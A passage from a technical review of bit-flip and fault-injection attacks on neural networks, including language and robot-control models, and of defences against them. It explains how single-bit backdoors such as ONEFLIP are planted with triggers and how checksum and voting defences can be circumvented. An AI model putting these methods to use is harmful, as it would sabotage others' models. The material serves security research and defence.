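These unusually large activations tend to stay in the same positions whatever the input, which makes them useful to an attacker. They could explain why the most damaging bits cluster in different blocks in different models, because the large activations may appear at different depths.

Research on "super weights", individual weights whose removal ruins a language model, supports the same conclusion. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set the known super weights of OLMo-1B to zero. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by a factor of 3,663. Flipping a weight's sign changes it twice as much as setting it to zero.

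They also looked for the weights behind the largest activations in OLMo-1B. The same nine positions came up for all 1,000 text samples, ranging from layer 1 to layer 12 of 16. In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues removed weights chosen by size alone and found no measurable effect. Size is therefore an unreliable guide to which weights are critical, and the critical ones are not confined to the first few layers.

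### Robot models with critical bits at both ends

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, searched for damaging bits in models that take camera images and an instruction and output a robot's movements. Much as Guo and colleagues did, they multiplied each weight's slope by the amount a flip would change the weight. Their search included nearly all the layers that generate movements.

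| Model | How it produces a movement | Flips needed for 0% success | Where the chosen bits were |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | picks from a fixed list of values | 1 to 5 | layer 1 of the language model |
| OpenVLA-OFT | calculates the values directly | 1 | layer 1 and the output head |
| π0 | starts from random noise and refines it in ten steps | about 100 | mostly the last layer of the part that generates movements |

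On one set of simulated tasks, flipping three bits reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 88% to zero, with no successes in 50 attempts. Each movement a robot makes affects what it sees before the next one, so small errors can add up over an attempt of about 200 steps. An image classifier's error on one picture doesn't affect the next.

The results for OpenVLA favor attacking early layers, while those for π0 favor attacking late ones. In OpenVLA-OFT both ends were vulnerable, and a successful attack needed only one bit flip in the output head. Gao and colleagues also tested a physical robot arm controlled by π0.5, a newer model of the same kind as π0. They changed 100 weights in software, 99 of them in the final output layer, and the robot failed all 20 attempts to put a block in a bowl. It had succeeded 14 times before the change, and 16 times with 100 random flips.

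The location of the most damaging bits in π0 also depended on the goal of the search. The bits in the last layer came from a search for flips that push every movement in the same direction. When Gao and colleagues searched for large changes to the movements in any direction, the chosen bits were often in layer 12 instead, and the attack needed about 1,000 flips.

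## Searches with known weights: forcing a chosen wrong answer

If an attacker ruins a network, its owner soon notices because nearly every answer is wrong. *One bit Flip is All You Need* (2023) lists two other goals for bit-flip attacks. One is to change the answer for particular inputs, and the other is to plant a backdoor (also called a trojan), which makes the network give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a certain trigger. In both cases the attacker usually wants the network to work normally otherwise. Attackers with these goals have mostly changed weights or biases in the output layer.

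### Why the output layer gives control

The logit of class k is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs:

yₖ = wₖ₁h₁ + wₖ₂h₂ + … + wₖₙhₙ + bₖ

Each weight and bias in the final layer belongs to one class, so changing it moves only that class's logit. A weight in an earlier layer affects a neuron that usually feeds every class, so changing it moves many logits.

An attacker can raise a class through its bias or through its weights. Adding Δb to the bias raises the logit by Δb for every picture. Adding Δw to the weight from neuron j raises it by

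Δw × hⱼ

which depends on how strongly that neuron responds to the picture.

In the earlier example, the logits were 4.0 for "3", 2.5 for "8" and 1.0 for "5". To make the network answer "5", the attacker has to raise the logit for "5" by more than 3.0, say by 3.6. Suppose the last hidden layer has three neurons, which output 3, 0 and 1 for this picture and 0, 4 and 1 for another picture whose answer the attacker doesn't want to change.

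| Change to the parameters of "5" | Rise for the chosen picture | Rise for the other picture |
|---|---|---|
| Bias + 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| First weight + 1.2 | 3.6 | 0 |
| First weight + 1.08, third weight + 0.36 | 3.6 | 0.36 |

All three changes give the attacker the answer "5". Changing the bias also pushes every other picture toward "5", whereas changing the first weight affects only pictures that activate the first neuron. Pictures that resemble the chosen one would probably activate that neuron too, so changing even a well-chosen weight can cause some unwanted errors.

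### The single bias attack of 2017

Liu, Wei and colleagues described two attacks in *Fault injection attack on deep neural network* (2017), a year before the laser experiment. They simulated both on convolutional networks that classified MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. Their single bias attack makes the simplest change in the table. It increases the output bias of the class that the attacker wants, according to *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021).

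A larger output bias always favours its own class. If the chosen class B trails the leading class A, adding Δb changes the gap from

y_A − y_B

to

y_A − y_B − Δb

and B overtakes A once Δb exceeds the original gap. With a large enough bias, B beats every other class on every picture. The attacker doesn't need to know which picture comes next, but the network then gives the same answer each time, which is hard to hide.

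The attack also works on a hidden neuron's bias, but Dumont and colleagues report that this requires ReLU and a severe change to the bias. The activation function explains both conditions. Let z be the neuron's weighted sum, f its activation function and vₖ the weight from this neuron to class k. If the neuron is in the last hidden layer, adding Δb to its bias changes the logit of class k by

vₖ × [f(z + Δb) − f(z)]

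The part in brackets can't exceed 1 with sigmoid or 2 with tanh, however large the bias becomes. With ReLU, it grows by one for every one added to the bias, once the neuron is active. Changing a hidden bias in a sigmoid network could still make it misclassify a picture that it only just gets right, but usually not one that it gets right by a wide margin.

Suppose the neuron's weights are 0.2 for "3", 0.5 for "8" and 0.4 for "5". If its output rises by u, "8" gains 0.3u on "3", so u must exceed 5 to overcome the gap of 1.5. A ReLU neuron's output can rise that much, but a sigmoid neuron's can't because it stays between 0 and 1.

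In the same example, the attacker can't make the network answer "5" by raising this neuron's output, because "8" starts ahead and rises faster. As the output grows, the network eventually chooses the class with the largest weight from that neuron. An attacker who wants "5" must therefore find a neuron whose largest weight goes to "5". *Fault Sneaking Attack*, described below, mentions that the method of Liu and colleagues begins by finding the "sink class", which is presumably the class the network chooses as a given bias grows.

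In earlier layers, the result is harder to predict because the change also has to pass through the layers in between.

### Changing many weights by gradient

The second attack, the gradient descent attack, is designed to change the network's answer for one picture while affecting its answers for others as little as possible. It calculates how each parameter affects the probability of the chosen class for that picture, then adjusts the parameters in small steps to raise that probability.

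In the output layer, the slope of a logit with respect to a weight is simply the activation that the weight multiplies. The gradient therefore changes the weights in proportion to the activations h, as in the last row of the table. If the target logit rises by Δ for the chosen picture, then for another picture with activations h′ it rises by

Δ × (h₁h′₁ + h₂h′₂ + … + hₙh′ₙ) / (h₁² + h₂² + … + hₙ²)

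The more the two pictures activate different neurons, the smaller this unwanted rise. (The full attack may also lower the weights of competing classes.)

An attack that follows the gradient changes nearly every weight attached to an active neuron, which is too many for most fault attacks. Liu and colleagues therefore reduced the number of changes by repeatedly undoing the smallest one and checking that the network still misclassified the picture. Dumont and colleagues put the number of remaining changes at around a thousand. They note that this number depended strongly on the layer, as did the accuracy lost to the single bias attack. For a typical ResNet on CIFAR-10, the gradient attack still needed hundreds of faults.

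Like many attacks from this period, it assumed floating-point weights. With 8-bit integer weights, an attacker may have to spread one large change over several weights.

### The fault sneaking attack

Two years later, *Fault Sneaking Attack* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to several pictures, each with its own wrong answer. The attacker knows the whole network and where the computer stores its parameters, and can change any parameter to any value. The attacker supplies a set of pictures, picks the ones to misclassify and names a wrong answer for each. The search must produce those wrong answers by changing as few parameters as possible, while keeping the answers to the remaining pictures unchanged.

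For a picture that should receive label t, the search uses the penalty

max(highest other logit − logit of t, 0)

which is zero as soon as t has the highest score. The pictures to protect have the same penalty, with their correct label as t. The search then alternates between two steps. One adjusts the parameters to lower the penalties, and the other cancels every change below a certain size.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on two networks with the same design, four convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The MNIST version was 99.5% accurate and the CIFAR-10 version 79.5%. They compared the MNIST network's fully connected layers by allowing changes in only one layer at a time, without requiring the network's answers on other pictures to stay the same. The percentages in the table are calculated from their counts.

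| Layer open to change | Parameters | Changed for 1 picture | Changed for 16 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fully connected | 205,000 | 14,016 (7%) | 120,597 (59%) |
| Second fully connected | 40,200 | 5,390 (13%) | 34,069 (85%) |
| Last fully connected | 2,010 | 222 (11%) | 1,755 (87%) |

The search changed 63 times fewer parameters in the last layer than in the first fully connected layer. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the last layer's more direct influence on the output, and they modified only that layer in the rest of their experiments.

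Layer size could also explain the difference in counts. The last layer has only 2,010 parameters, so the search could not have changed 14,016 there. As a share of the layer, the changes for one picture were smallest in the first fully connected layer. The search also changed many more parameters than necessary. It changed 222 to alter one picture's answer with no others to protect, although by the algebra above, raising one output bias is enough. The comparison therefore reflects the search as much as the layers, and it leaves out the convolutional layers.

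When Zhao and colleagues allowed only bias changes in the last layer, the search succeeded for one picture by changing two biases and for two pictures by changing four, but it failed for four or eight pictures. A bias adds the same amount for every picture, so the attacker's goals can conflict. If one picture must switch from A to B, the bias of B has to rise relative to that of A, but if another must switch from B to A, it has to fall. No set of biases can do both, but weight changes can if the two pictures activate different neurons.

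How well the attack stayed hidden depended mostly on how many pictures the attacker set the search to protect. The table shows accuracy on the full test sets after the attack. The number of pictures in the search includes those the attacker wanted the network to misclassify.

| Pictures in the search | MNIST, 1 to misclassify | MNIST, 16 to misclassify | CIFAR-10, 1 to misclassify | CIFAR-10, 16 to misclassify |
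|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 85.2% | 29.7% | 57.7% | 18.3% |
| 200 | 96.7% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 35.4% |
| 1,000 | 98.7% | 96.9% | 78.5% | 76.4% |

With 1,000 pictures, changing one answer lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on MNIST and 1.0 on CIFAR-10. The smallest losses Liu and colleagues reported for one picture were 3.86 and 2.35 points. Even losses of 0.8 and 1.0 points amount to about 80 and 100 extra errors among 10,000 test pictures. An owner who checks a few hundred answers might not notice the drop.

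When the attacker targeted fewer than about ten pictures, nearly all of them received the chosen wrong answers. Targeting more pictures left the number of successes at around ten. Zhao and colleagues saw this as a limit on what the last layer's parameters can hide, so the layer with the most direct control over the answer may also have the least room for a complicated attack.

### One bit and a trigger

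A backdoor avoids much of this conflict because the attacker can also change the input. For example, a classifier might label ordinary speed limit signs correctly but label any that carry the attacker's mark as stop signs. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *TBT*, planted such a backdoor with bit flips, without interfering with training. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022) includes both an attack on a single unmodified picture and one on any picture that contains a trigger.

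These early backdoors required many flips. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, put the number at tens or even hundreds, which they considered infeasible on real memory. Their own attack, ONEFLIP, flips one bit in a floating-point network. The attacker

1. chooses a weight in the classification layer (the output layer) that connects some neuron j to the target class,
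2. designs a trigger that makes neuron j respond much more strongly than usual,
3. flips one bit of the weight to make it larger.

If the weight changes from w to w′, the target class gains

(w′ − w) × hⱼ

The trigger makes hⱼ large, so the gain is large when the trigger is present and small otherwise. The same product explained why flips in weights with unusually large inputs did so much damage to language models, but here the attacker creates the large input deliberately.

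The choice of bit affects whether ordinary pictures also go to the target class. A weight of 0.005, which is 1.28 × 2^(−8), has a stored exponent of 119, or 01110111 in binary. Flipping the highest bit would turn the weight into about 1.7 × 10^36, so any picture that activated neuron j even slightly would go to the target class. Flipping the other zero, the bit worth 8, multiplies the weight by 256 and gives 1.28. If neuron j outputs 0.5 for an ordinary picture, the target logit rises by only about 0.6. If the trigger raises the output to 10, the logit rises by almost 13, which would easily overturn the margins in the examples above.

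A weight smaller than 1 stays below 2 after a bit flip unless the flipped bit is the highest exponent bit. An attacker who wants to hide therefore avoids flipping that bit, even though doing so causes the most damage in a floating-point network.

Li and colleagues tested ONEFLIP on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the traffic-sign set GTSRB, and ImageNet. Their networks included a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. On average, the networks gave the attacker's chosen answer for 99.6% of pictures with the trigger, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 0.06%, with a smallest loss of 0.005%. The attack also withstood existing defences against backdoors.

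One-bit backdoors also work on networks with integer weights. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025) introduced SOLEFLIP, a related attack on these networks. It succeeded on 98.9% of triggered inputs on average, with an average accuracy loss of 0.0%.

In both attacks, the attacker has to know the weights, flip a particular bit and include the trigger in every input they want misclassified. ONEFLIP works in the classification layer because the effect of one weight on one class is easy to calculate there. Its success shows that changing this layer is enough to create a backdoor, but it doesn't rule out backdoors in other layers.

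### What the memory allows

A search on a copy of the network can select any bit, but Rowhammer can flip only the weak ones. *A Survey of Bit-Flip Attacks on Deep Neural Network* (2023) gives an estimate that only 0.036% of the bits in a memory buffer can flip, and suggests that an attacker should expect to control about one flip per page. A page is the unit in which the operating system allocates memory, usually four kilobytes.

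Flipping two chosen bits in the same page is much harder than flipping one. A page contains 32,768 bits, so if 0.036% of cells are weak, it has about 12 weak cells. To flip one particular bit, the attacker needs a page with a weak cell in that position and must get the weights loaded there. If weak cells are scattered at random, a 128-megabyte buffer contains about 12 suitable pages. Some of those cells flip only in the wrong direction, but a few should work. The chance that at least one page in the buffer has weak cells in two chosen positions is only about 0.4%.

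This rules out the fault sneaking attack on such memory. The last layer of Zhao and colleagues' network takes up two pages in 32-bit format, and the search changed 222 of its parameters, more than a hundred per page. Targeting a larger layer doesn't help, since the search changed about 70 parameters per page in the first fully connected layer and 137 in the second. Setting a parameter to a particular value also usually takes several bit flips.

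The limit of one chosen flip per page affects the choice of layer when an attack needs a handful of flips. An 8-bit ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has about 11.2 million weights, which take up roughly 2,700 pages. Its output layer has 5,120 weights, which take up two or three. An attacker could therefore make thousands of chosen flips across the whole network but only two or three in the output layer, which gives the most control. The attacker must either find a single-bit attack, such as ONEFLIP, or spread the flips over earlier layers. The limit matters less for a classifier with 1,000 classes because its output layer is a hundred times larger.

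An attack called ROBBIN (2026) starts with the flips that a given memory chip will produce. The attacker then looks for the most useful of these flips, whichever layers they fall in. If 0.036% of the bits can be flipped and the attacker cannot choose where the weights are loaded, the ResNet-18 example has about 32,000 possible flips, of which only about 15 are in the output layer. The best flip for a chosen error may therefore be in an earlier layer, because the earlier layers contain so many more candidates.

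Extra flips can also expose an attacker who wants to stay hidden. A page with one suitable weak cell has about 11 other weak cells on average. Based on the estimate for VGG16, each random flip in a floating-point network has about a 1.3% chance of causing serious damage. If all 11 cells flipped, the damage would expose the attack about 13% of the time.

### Triggers inside the network

*The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* (2021) analyses an attacker who rewrites the weights and bias of a single hidden neuron so that one trigger input produces a chosen output, while the answers on the owner's validation pictures stay the same. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the attacked layer was near the end. The researchers ranked its 128 neurons by the size of their outgoing weights and removed them one at a time to measure how often the network's answers stayed the same. A neuron with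 small outgoing weights contributes little, so an attacker can take it over without much effect on ordinary pictures.

Attackers can cause faults during training. *FooBaR* (2021) used faults in intermediate values to set up later misbehaviour. Cai, Zhang and Yao (2022) investigated the same possibility with Rowhammer, by flipping bits in a network's feature maps as it trained.

In 2026, Hommes and colleagues used a fault to trigger a backdoor instead of to plant one. The attacker first plants a backdoor that responds to a certain change in an intermediate feature map. It stays inactive until an electromagnetic pulse creates that change by forcing values in the processor's registers into a predictable state. They demonstrated the attack on convolutional networks running on a 32-bit microcontroller. Existing defences mostly look for triggers in the input, but the input image in this attack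 contains no trigger.

With this attack, controlling the network's answer depends less on faulting the output layer. The effects of an ordinary fault in the middle of a network are hard to predict, but an attacker who has trained the network to respond to a particular fault can choose the answer it produces. The layer's natural sensitivity then matters less than whether the attacker can reliably create the same change there. The attacker must have access to the network before its owner deploys it.

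### How far the attacker's goal explains the choice of layer

When attackers know the weights, the best layer to target depends a good deal on their goal. To cause one particular error, they need to raise one class's score and leave the rest alone, which is easiest in the output layer. An attacker who wants general damage does better to corrupt features that all the classes use, as the early-layer sign flips did. This fits the earlier 8-bit VGG16 results, where flips in the first layer did far more damage than flips in the last. Each flip in the last layer could move only one of the ten logits, and only by a limited amount.

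The distinction between layers is weaker with floating-point weights. The two flips of the 0.005 weight affect the same layer, but they change the weight by such different amounts that one would plant a backdoor and the other would make the network useless.

Searches for general damage do not always end up in the early layers either. In the robot model π0, a search for bit flips that push every movement in the same direction selected mostly flips in the last layer, whereas a search for large changes in any direction did not. A search for a consistent error may therefore favour late layers even if the attacker is not trying to hide the error.

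The 2018 advice to target the last hidden layer was meant for an attacker who would accept any wrong answer and did not know the weights, and the difference in goals doesn't account for it. The bias and weight attacks in this section favour the output layer because the attacker knows which parameter belongs to which class, and most also require knowing how strongly each neuron responds to a given picture. Without that knowledge, a fault in a random output weight helps or harms a random class. The argmax glitch is the closest match for the uninformed attacker because it targets a chosen class without using the weights, but it acts on the comparison of the finished scores, not on the last hidden layer.

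## Trials of protecting selected layers

A defence can also show where a network is weak. If protecting a few weights restores accuracy under attack, those weights accounted for much of the network's vulnerability to that attack. But an attacker who knows about the protection may find other bits that do as much damage, so the result depends on whether the attacker can change targets.

### Guarding the largest weights

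Galil and colleagues used the ranking from their sign-flip attack to choose which weights to protect. They suggest storing several copies of each chosen weight's sign bit and taking a majority vote, or adding an error-correcting code. They tested the idea against progressive bit search with up to ten flips. The table gives the relative accuracy drop.

| Network | No guard | About 0.001% of weights guarded | About 1% of weights guarded |
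|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.9% | 58.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.9% | 39.1% | 1.3% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 44.3% |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 82.3% | 40.5% | 0.2% |

Galil and colleagues tested protecting selected weights in four networks. In ResNet-50, protecting about 250 weights prevented more than half of the damage. Protecting 1% of the weights almost stopped the attack on three of the networks, but MobileNet-V2 still lost 44.3% of its accuracy, even though the paper reports success on every network tested.

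Most of the risk from this search therefore came from a small set of weights, but these were not necessarily all in early layers. The first ten convolutional layers of ResNet-50 hold about 206,000 weights, so the 250,000 protected weights must have included some in later layers. A direct test of position would protect the same number of weights at each end of the network, which Galil and colleagues did not try.

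They also flipped 100,000 random sign bits in the 16 networks that such flips damage most. Guarding the largest 20% of weights greatly reduced the damage, while guarding a random 20% of the sign bits hardly helped. Both methods let about 80,000 flips through, so the benefit must come from which weights are guarded.

### Moving to other bits

Galil and colleagues do not state whether the search in their first trial could avoid the protected bits. The loss of 0.00% on ResNet-18 suggests that it couldn't, because ten well-chosen bit flips among the other 99% of the weights would probably cause some loss.

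An attacker can also target another bit of the same weight. In floating-point networks, protecting only the sign bits leaves the exponent bits exposed. Ten exponent flips removed 99.9% of ResNet-18's accuracy, compared with 70.6% for ten sign flips. In all three language models that Galil and colleagues tested, one chosen exponent flip in the first five blocks cut accuracy to zero.

In *Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge*, a master's thesis at Simon Fraser University, Abumandour (2024) tested a guard against exponent flips. The program stores the network's smallest and largest weights, and resets the highest exponent bit of any weight outside that range. In DenseNet121, an image classifier, the share of weights where one flip could remove a tenth of the accuracy fell from 32.4% to 0.09%. In DS-CNN, a small network that recognises spoken words, it fell from 52% to 7.9%. The check added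 about 2.5% to the running time on average. Because it treats every layer alike, its success is further evidence that which bit flips can matter more than which layer the flip is in.

A sign flip usually leaves a weight within the normal range, so this check would miss most of the flips that Galil and colleagues used. Sign flips get past other defences too. DeepNcode, which Breier and Hou helped design, stores each weight as a longer codeword so that a decoder can undo small errors. Galil and colleagues say an attacker could get around it by flipping enough bits to reach the valid codeword of a weight with the opposite sign. Storing only the sign of each weight doesn't help either, as ten flips removed 96.5% of the accuracy of a ResNet-18 stored this way.

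### The few parameters stored at high precision

Networks with 8-bit weights resist random bit flips better than floating-point networks, but they usually store some values with more than 8 bits. The chip adds the products of 8-bit weights and 8-bit activations in a 32-bit sum. It adds biases to the same sum, so most software stores them as 32-bit integers. Batch normalisation parameters also usually keep a higher precision. Flipping the top bit of a 32-bit bias changes it by about two billion steps, compared with 128 for an 8-bit weight.

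Abumandour assumed an attacker who knows the architecture and can flip bits in this part of the memory, but doesn't know the values and cannot choose which bits flip. In simulation, 14 random flips there, out of more than 58 million bits in the whole network, cut the accuracy of an 8-bit DenseNet121 on CIFAR-10 from 85% to 10%, which is no better than guessing. Fourteen is the median of 500 runs, although the thesis also gives an average of ten. ResNet-8 needed seven flips, but no practical number reduced ResNet-50 to guessing. When Abumandour spread 50 flips over the whole network, they did little damage to most of the models. With 20 flips, the targeted attack made GPT-2, an older language model, produce meaningless text in 32 of 50 trials.

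This attacker has about as little knowledge as the one Breier and colleagues considered in 2018, but targets a type of parameter instead of a layer. Biases and normalisation parameters occur throughout a network, so the result does not suggest that either the early or the late layers matter more.

To protect these parameters, Abumandour stored three copies of them and had the program take a majority vote each time it used them. The table shows how often 32 random bit flips reduced accuracy by at least a tenth.

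| Network | High-precision share of storage | One copy | Three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-CNN | 4.1% | 100.0% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-8 | 1.5% | 100.0% | 0.4% |
| DenseNet121 | 0.5% | 99.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.4% | 52.8% | 0.0% |

Protecting half a percent of DenseNet121 removed nearly all the risk from this attack. The two extra copies increased storage by at most 8.2% (in DS-CNN) and running time by 0.3% on average.

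The simulated flips fell at random across the three copies, so they rarely hit the same bit in two of them. An attacker who could choose the bits would corrupt the same bit in two copies, and the vote would then return the wrong value. The 8-bit weights also remain unprotected. Abumandour notes that an attacker who knows them can still run a bit search, and suggests that the owner run the same search before deployment and protect the bits it finds.

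### Checksums on groups of weights

A checksum is a short number calculated from a group of weights. The program stores it in advance, recalculates it while the network runs and looks for a difference. Suppose a group contains the integers 20, −35 and 7, and the checksum is their sum, −8. Flipping the top bit of 20 turns it into −108 and changes the sum to −136, so the program detects the fault. But if the top bit of −35 also flips, that weight becomes 93 and the sum returns to −8, so the program misses both faults.

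RADAR, a defence of this type, stores a two-bit signature for each group of weights and switches off any group whose signature no longer matches. Liu and Chen tested it on language models, using groups of 512 weights. In three models, they already knew of a single bit flip that caused a collapse. An attacker who knew the full setup could still cause each collapse with two flips, because the second restored the signature.

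RADAR did worse than no defence when about three in every 10,000 bits flipped at random. A group of 512 weights has 4,096 bits, so about 70% of the groups would contain at least one flip. RADAR switched off so much of each model that all 1,000 trials on each of four models ended in collapse, compared with at most 3.4% without it. RADAR's designers intended it for far less damage, and Liu and Chen caution that the result doesn't measure how well it detects faults in general.

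The signatures increased storage by 0.049%. On a modern graphics processor, checking them increased the time to read a prompt by 2% to 5% and the time to generate each token by up to 131%.

### Comparing duplicate neurons

Checksums cover the stored weights but not the calculation that uses them. In 2021, Feng, Ye and colleagues, in *Runtime Fault Injection Detection for FPGA-based DNN Execution Using Siamese Path Verification*, checked intermediate values instead. They added a second copy of selected neurons, with the same inputs and weights. If the original outputs y and the copy outputs y′, two extra neurons calculate

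max(0, y − y′) and max(0, y′ − y)

Both check values are zero if the outputs of the two copies agree, and one is positive if they differ. Two values are necessary because ReLU sets a negative difference to zero. Later layers carry any positive value to the output, where the user can see it. The check can detect a fault in the weights or calculation of a selected neuron, but not an error in the inputs that both copies share.

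Feng and colleagues tested layer protection on an MNIST network with layers of 200, 50 and 10 neurons. They changed the largest 1% to 9% of the weights in a layer and assumed that a check protected a fixed share of them. With 30% of every layer protected, faults in the output layer did the most damage and faults in the first layer did the least. Accuracy improved when they protected 20% of the first two layers and 60% of the output layer.

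This result clearly supports the idea that faults near the output do more harm. Seven percent of the output layer is only 35 weights, compared with about 11,000 for the first layer, so the output layer was more fragile even though it received far fewer faults. Guarding it also adds little overhead, since raising its protection from 30% to 60% covers only 150 more weights. The new allocation covers about a third fewer weights in total than the old one. However, the attacker had to know the weights to find the largest ones, and Feng and colleagues tested only one small, fully connected network. They did not report what share of faults the check detected.

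### Rotating the weights of a language model

Liu and Chen's own defence, Rotated Robustness, doesn't try to detect faults. It spreads unusually large activations over many positions so that no single weight multiplies a very large number. If x is a row of activations, W the weight matrix and Q a rotation matrix, then

xW = (xQ)(QᵀW)

because Q multiplied by its transpose Qᵀ leaves everything unchanged. The owner stores QᵀW in place of W, and the model applies Q to the activations as it runs.

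Take two activations, 6 and 0.2, with weights of 0.5 and 0.3. The output is 3.06. One simple rotation replaces a pair (a, b) with

((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2)

so the activations become 4.38 and 4.10, the weights become 0.57 and 0.14, and the output is still 3.06. An error of 1 in the first weight used to change the output by 6 but now changes it by only 4.38. Spread over 512 positions, an activation of 6 contributes only about 0.27 to each.

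Liu and Chen reran progressive bit search against each defended model, so the attacker could choose new targets. Without a defence, perplexity rose above 100 within 2 to 18 flips in all eight models. With rotation, perplexity stayed below 100 in six models through all 100 flips, and exceeded it in the other two after 79 and 99 flips. None of the rotated models collapsed in the random-flip trials that RADAR failed.

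They also found that an attacker would have to change between 1,906 and 12,197 stored bits in the rotated model to recreate each of the three known one-bit failures. Other attacks on the rotated model may need fewer changes.

The rotation increased storage by 0.1% to 0.6%, the time to read a prompt by 5% to 14% and the time to generate a token by 0.5% to 10%. It protects only the weights of the linear layers (the large matrix multiplications), not the word embeddings, normalisation parameters or scale factors.

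All three original one-bit failures were in layer 1 or 2, which fits the case for attacking early layers, but that is too few to rule out similar weights in later layers. A control experiment by Liu and Chen gives stronger evidence about the cause. They kept the amount of mixing the same but assigned it to activations at random instead of mixing the largest ones most. After 100 flips, Llama-2-7B's perplexity was about 181,000 with random assignment and 5.31 with the proper rotation. Protection therefore depended on mixing the largest activations most, wherever in the model they occurred.

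### Error-correcting memory and GPUThor

Error-correcting memory protects all the data it holds, whichever layer the data belongs to. Error-correcting DDR4 memory, for example, adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data. Each check bit records whether a certain subset of the bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If one bit flips, the pattern of mismatches identifies it and the memory corrects it. Two flips produce a pattern that matches no single bit, so the memory reports an error it cannot correct. Three flips can produce the same pattern as one flip elsewhere, in which case the memory changes a correct bit and passes on wrong data without a warning.

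Error correction stopped the GPUHammer attack, and Nvidia recommended it to customers in July 2025. In August 2026 the same University of Toronto group published GPUThor. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes it as the first attack to defeat error correction on Nvidia graphics processors. According to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), the researchers hammered one memory bank of an RTX A6000 workstation card for a day with error correction on, causing 11 errors that the memory detected but could not correct and one that it did not detect.

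Each detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets it, so an attacker could take a model out of service about every two hours. The researchers also gained full control of the host computer. With that control, an attacker could presumably overwrite the weights in any layer directly, without Rowhammer.

GPUThor's success does not mean that one-flip attacks on models work on error-correcting memory. The memory still corrects single flips, and an error it misses usually leaves several wrong bits, so a backdoor designed around one flipped bit would not behave as planned. At one missed error per day in a memory bank, the attacker also has little chance of hitting a chosen weight. Error correction was off when Lin and colleagues used GPUHammer to ruin image classifiers.

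### Which faults each defence covers

| Defence | Stored weights | Computation | Final comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded sign bits | selected signs | no | no |
| Range check | large changes in any layer | no | no |
| Three copies | biases and other high-precision parameters | no | no |
| Group checksums | every group checked | no | no |
| Duplicate neurons | selected neurons | selected neurons | no |
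| Rotation | linear layers | no | no |
| Error-correcting memory | everything in that memory | no | no |
| Loop counts and repeated checks in softmax or argmax | no | no | yes |

Most of these defences would not stop the 2018 laser attack, which left the stored weights intact. Of the defences in the table, only duplicate neurons could detect that fault in a hidden layer. They could do so only if the laser hit a neuron with a copy and did not disturb the copy in the same way.
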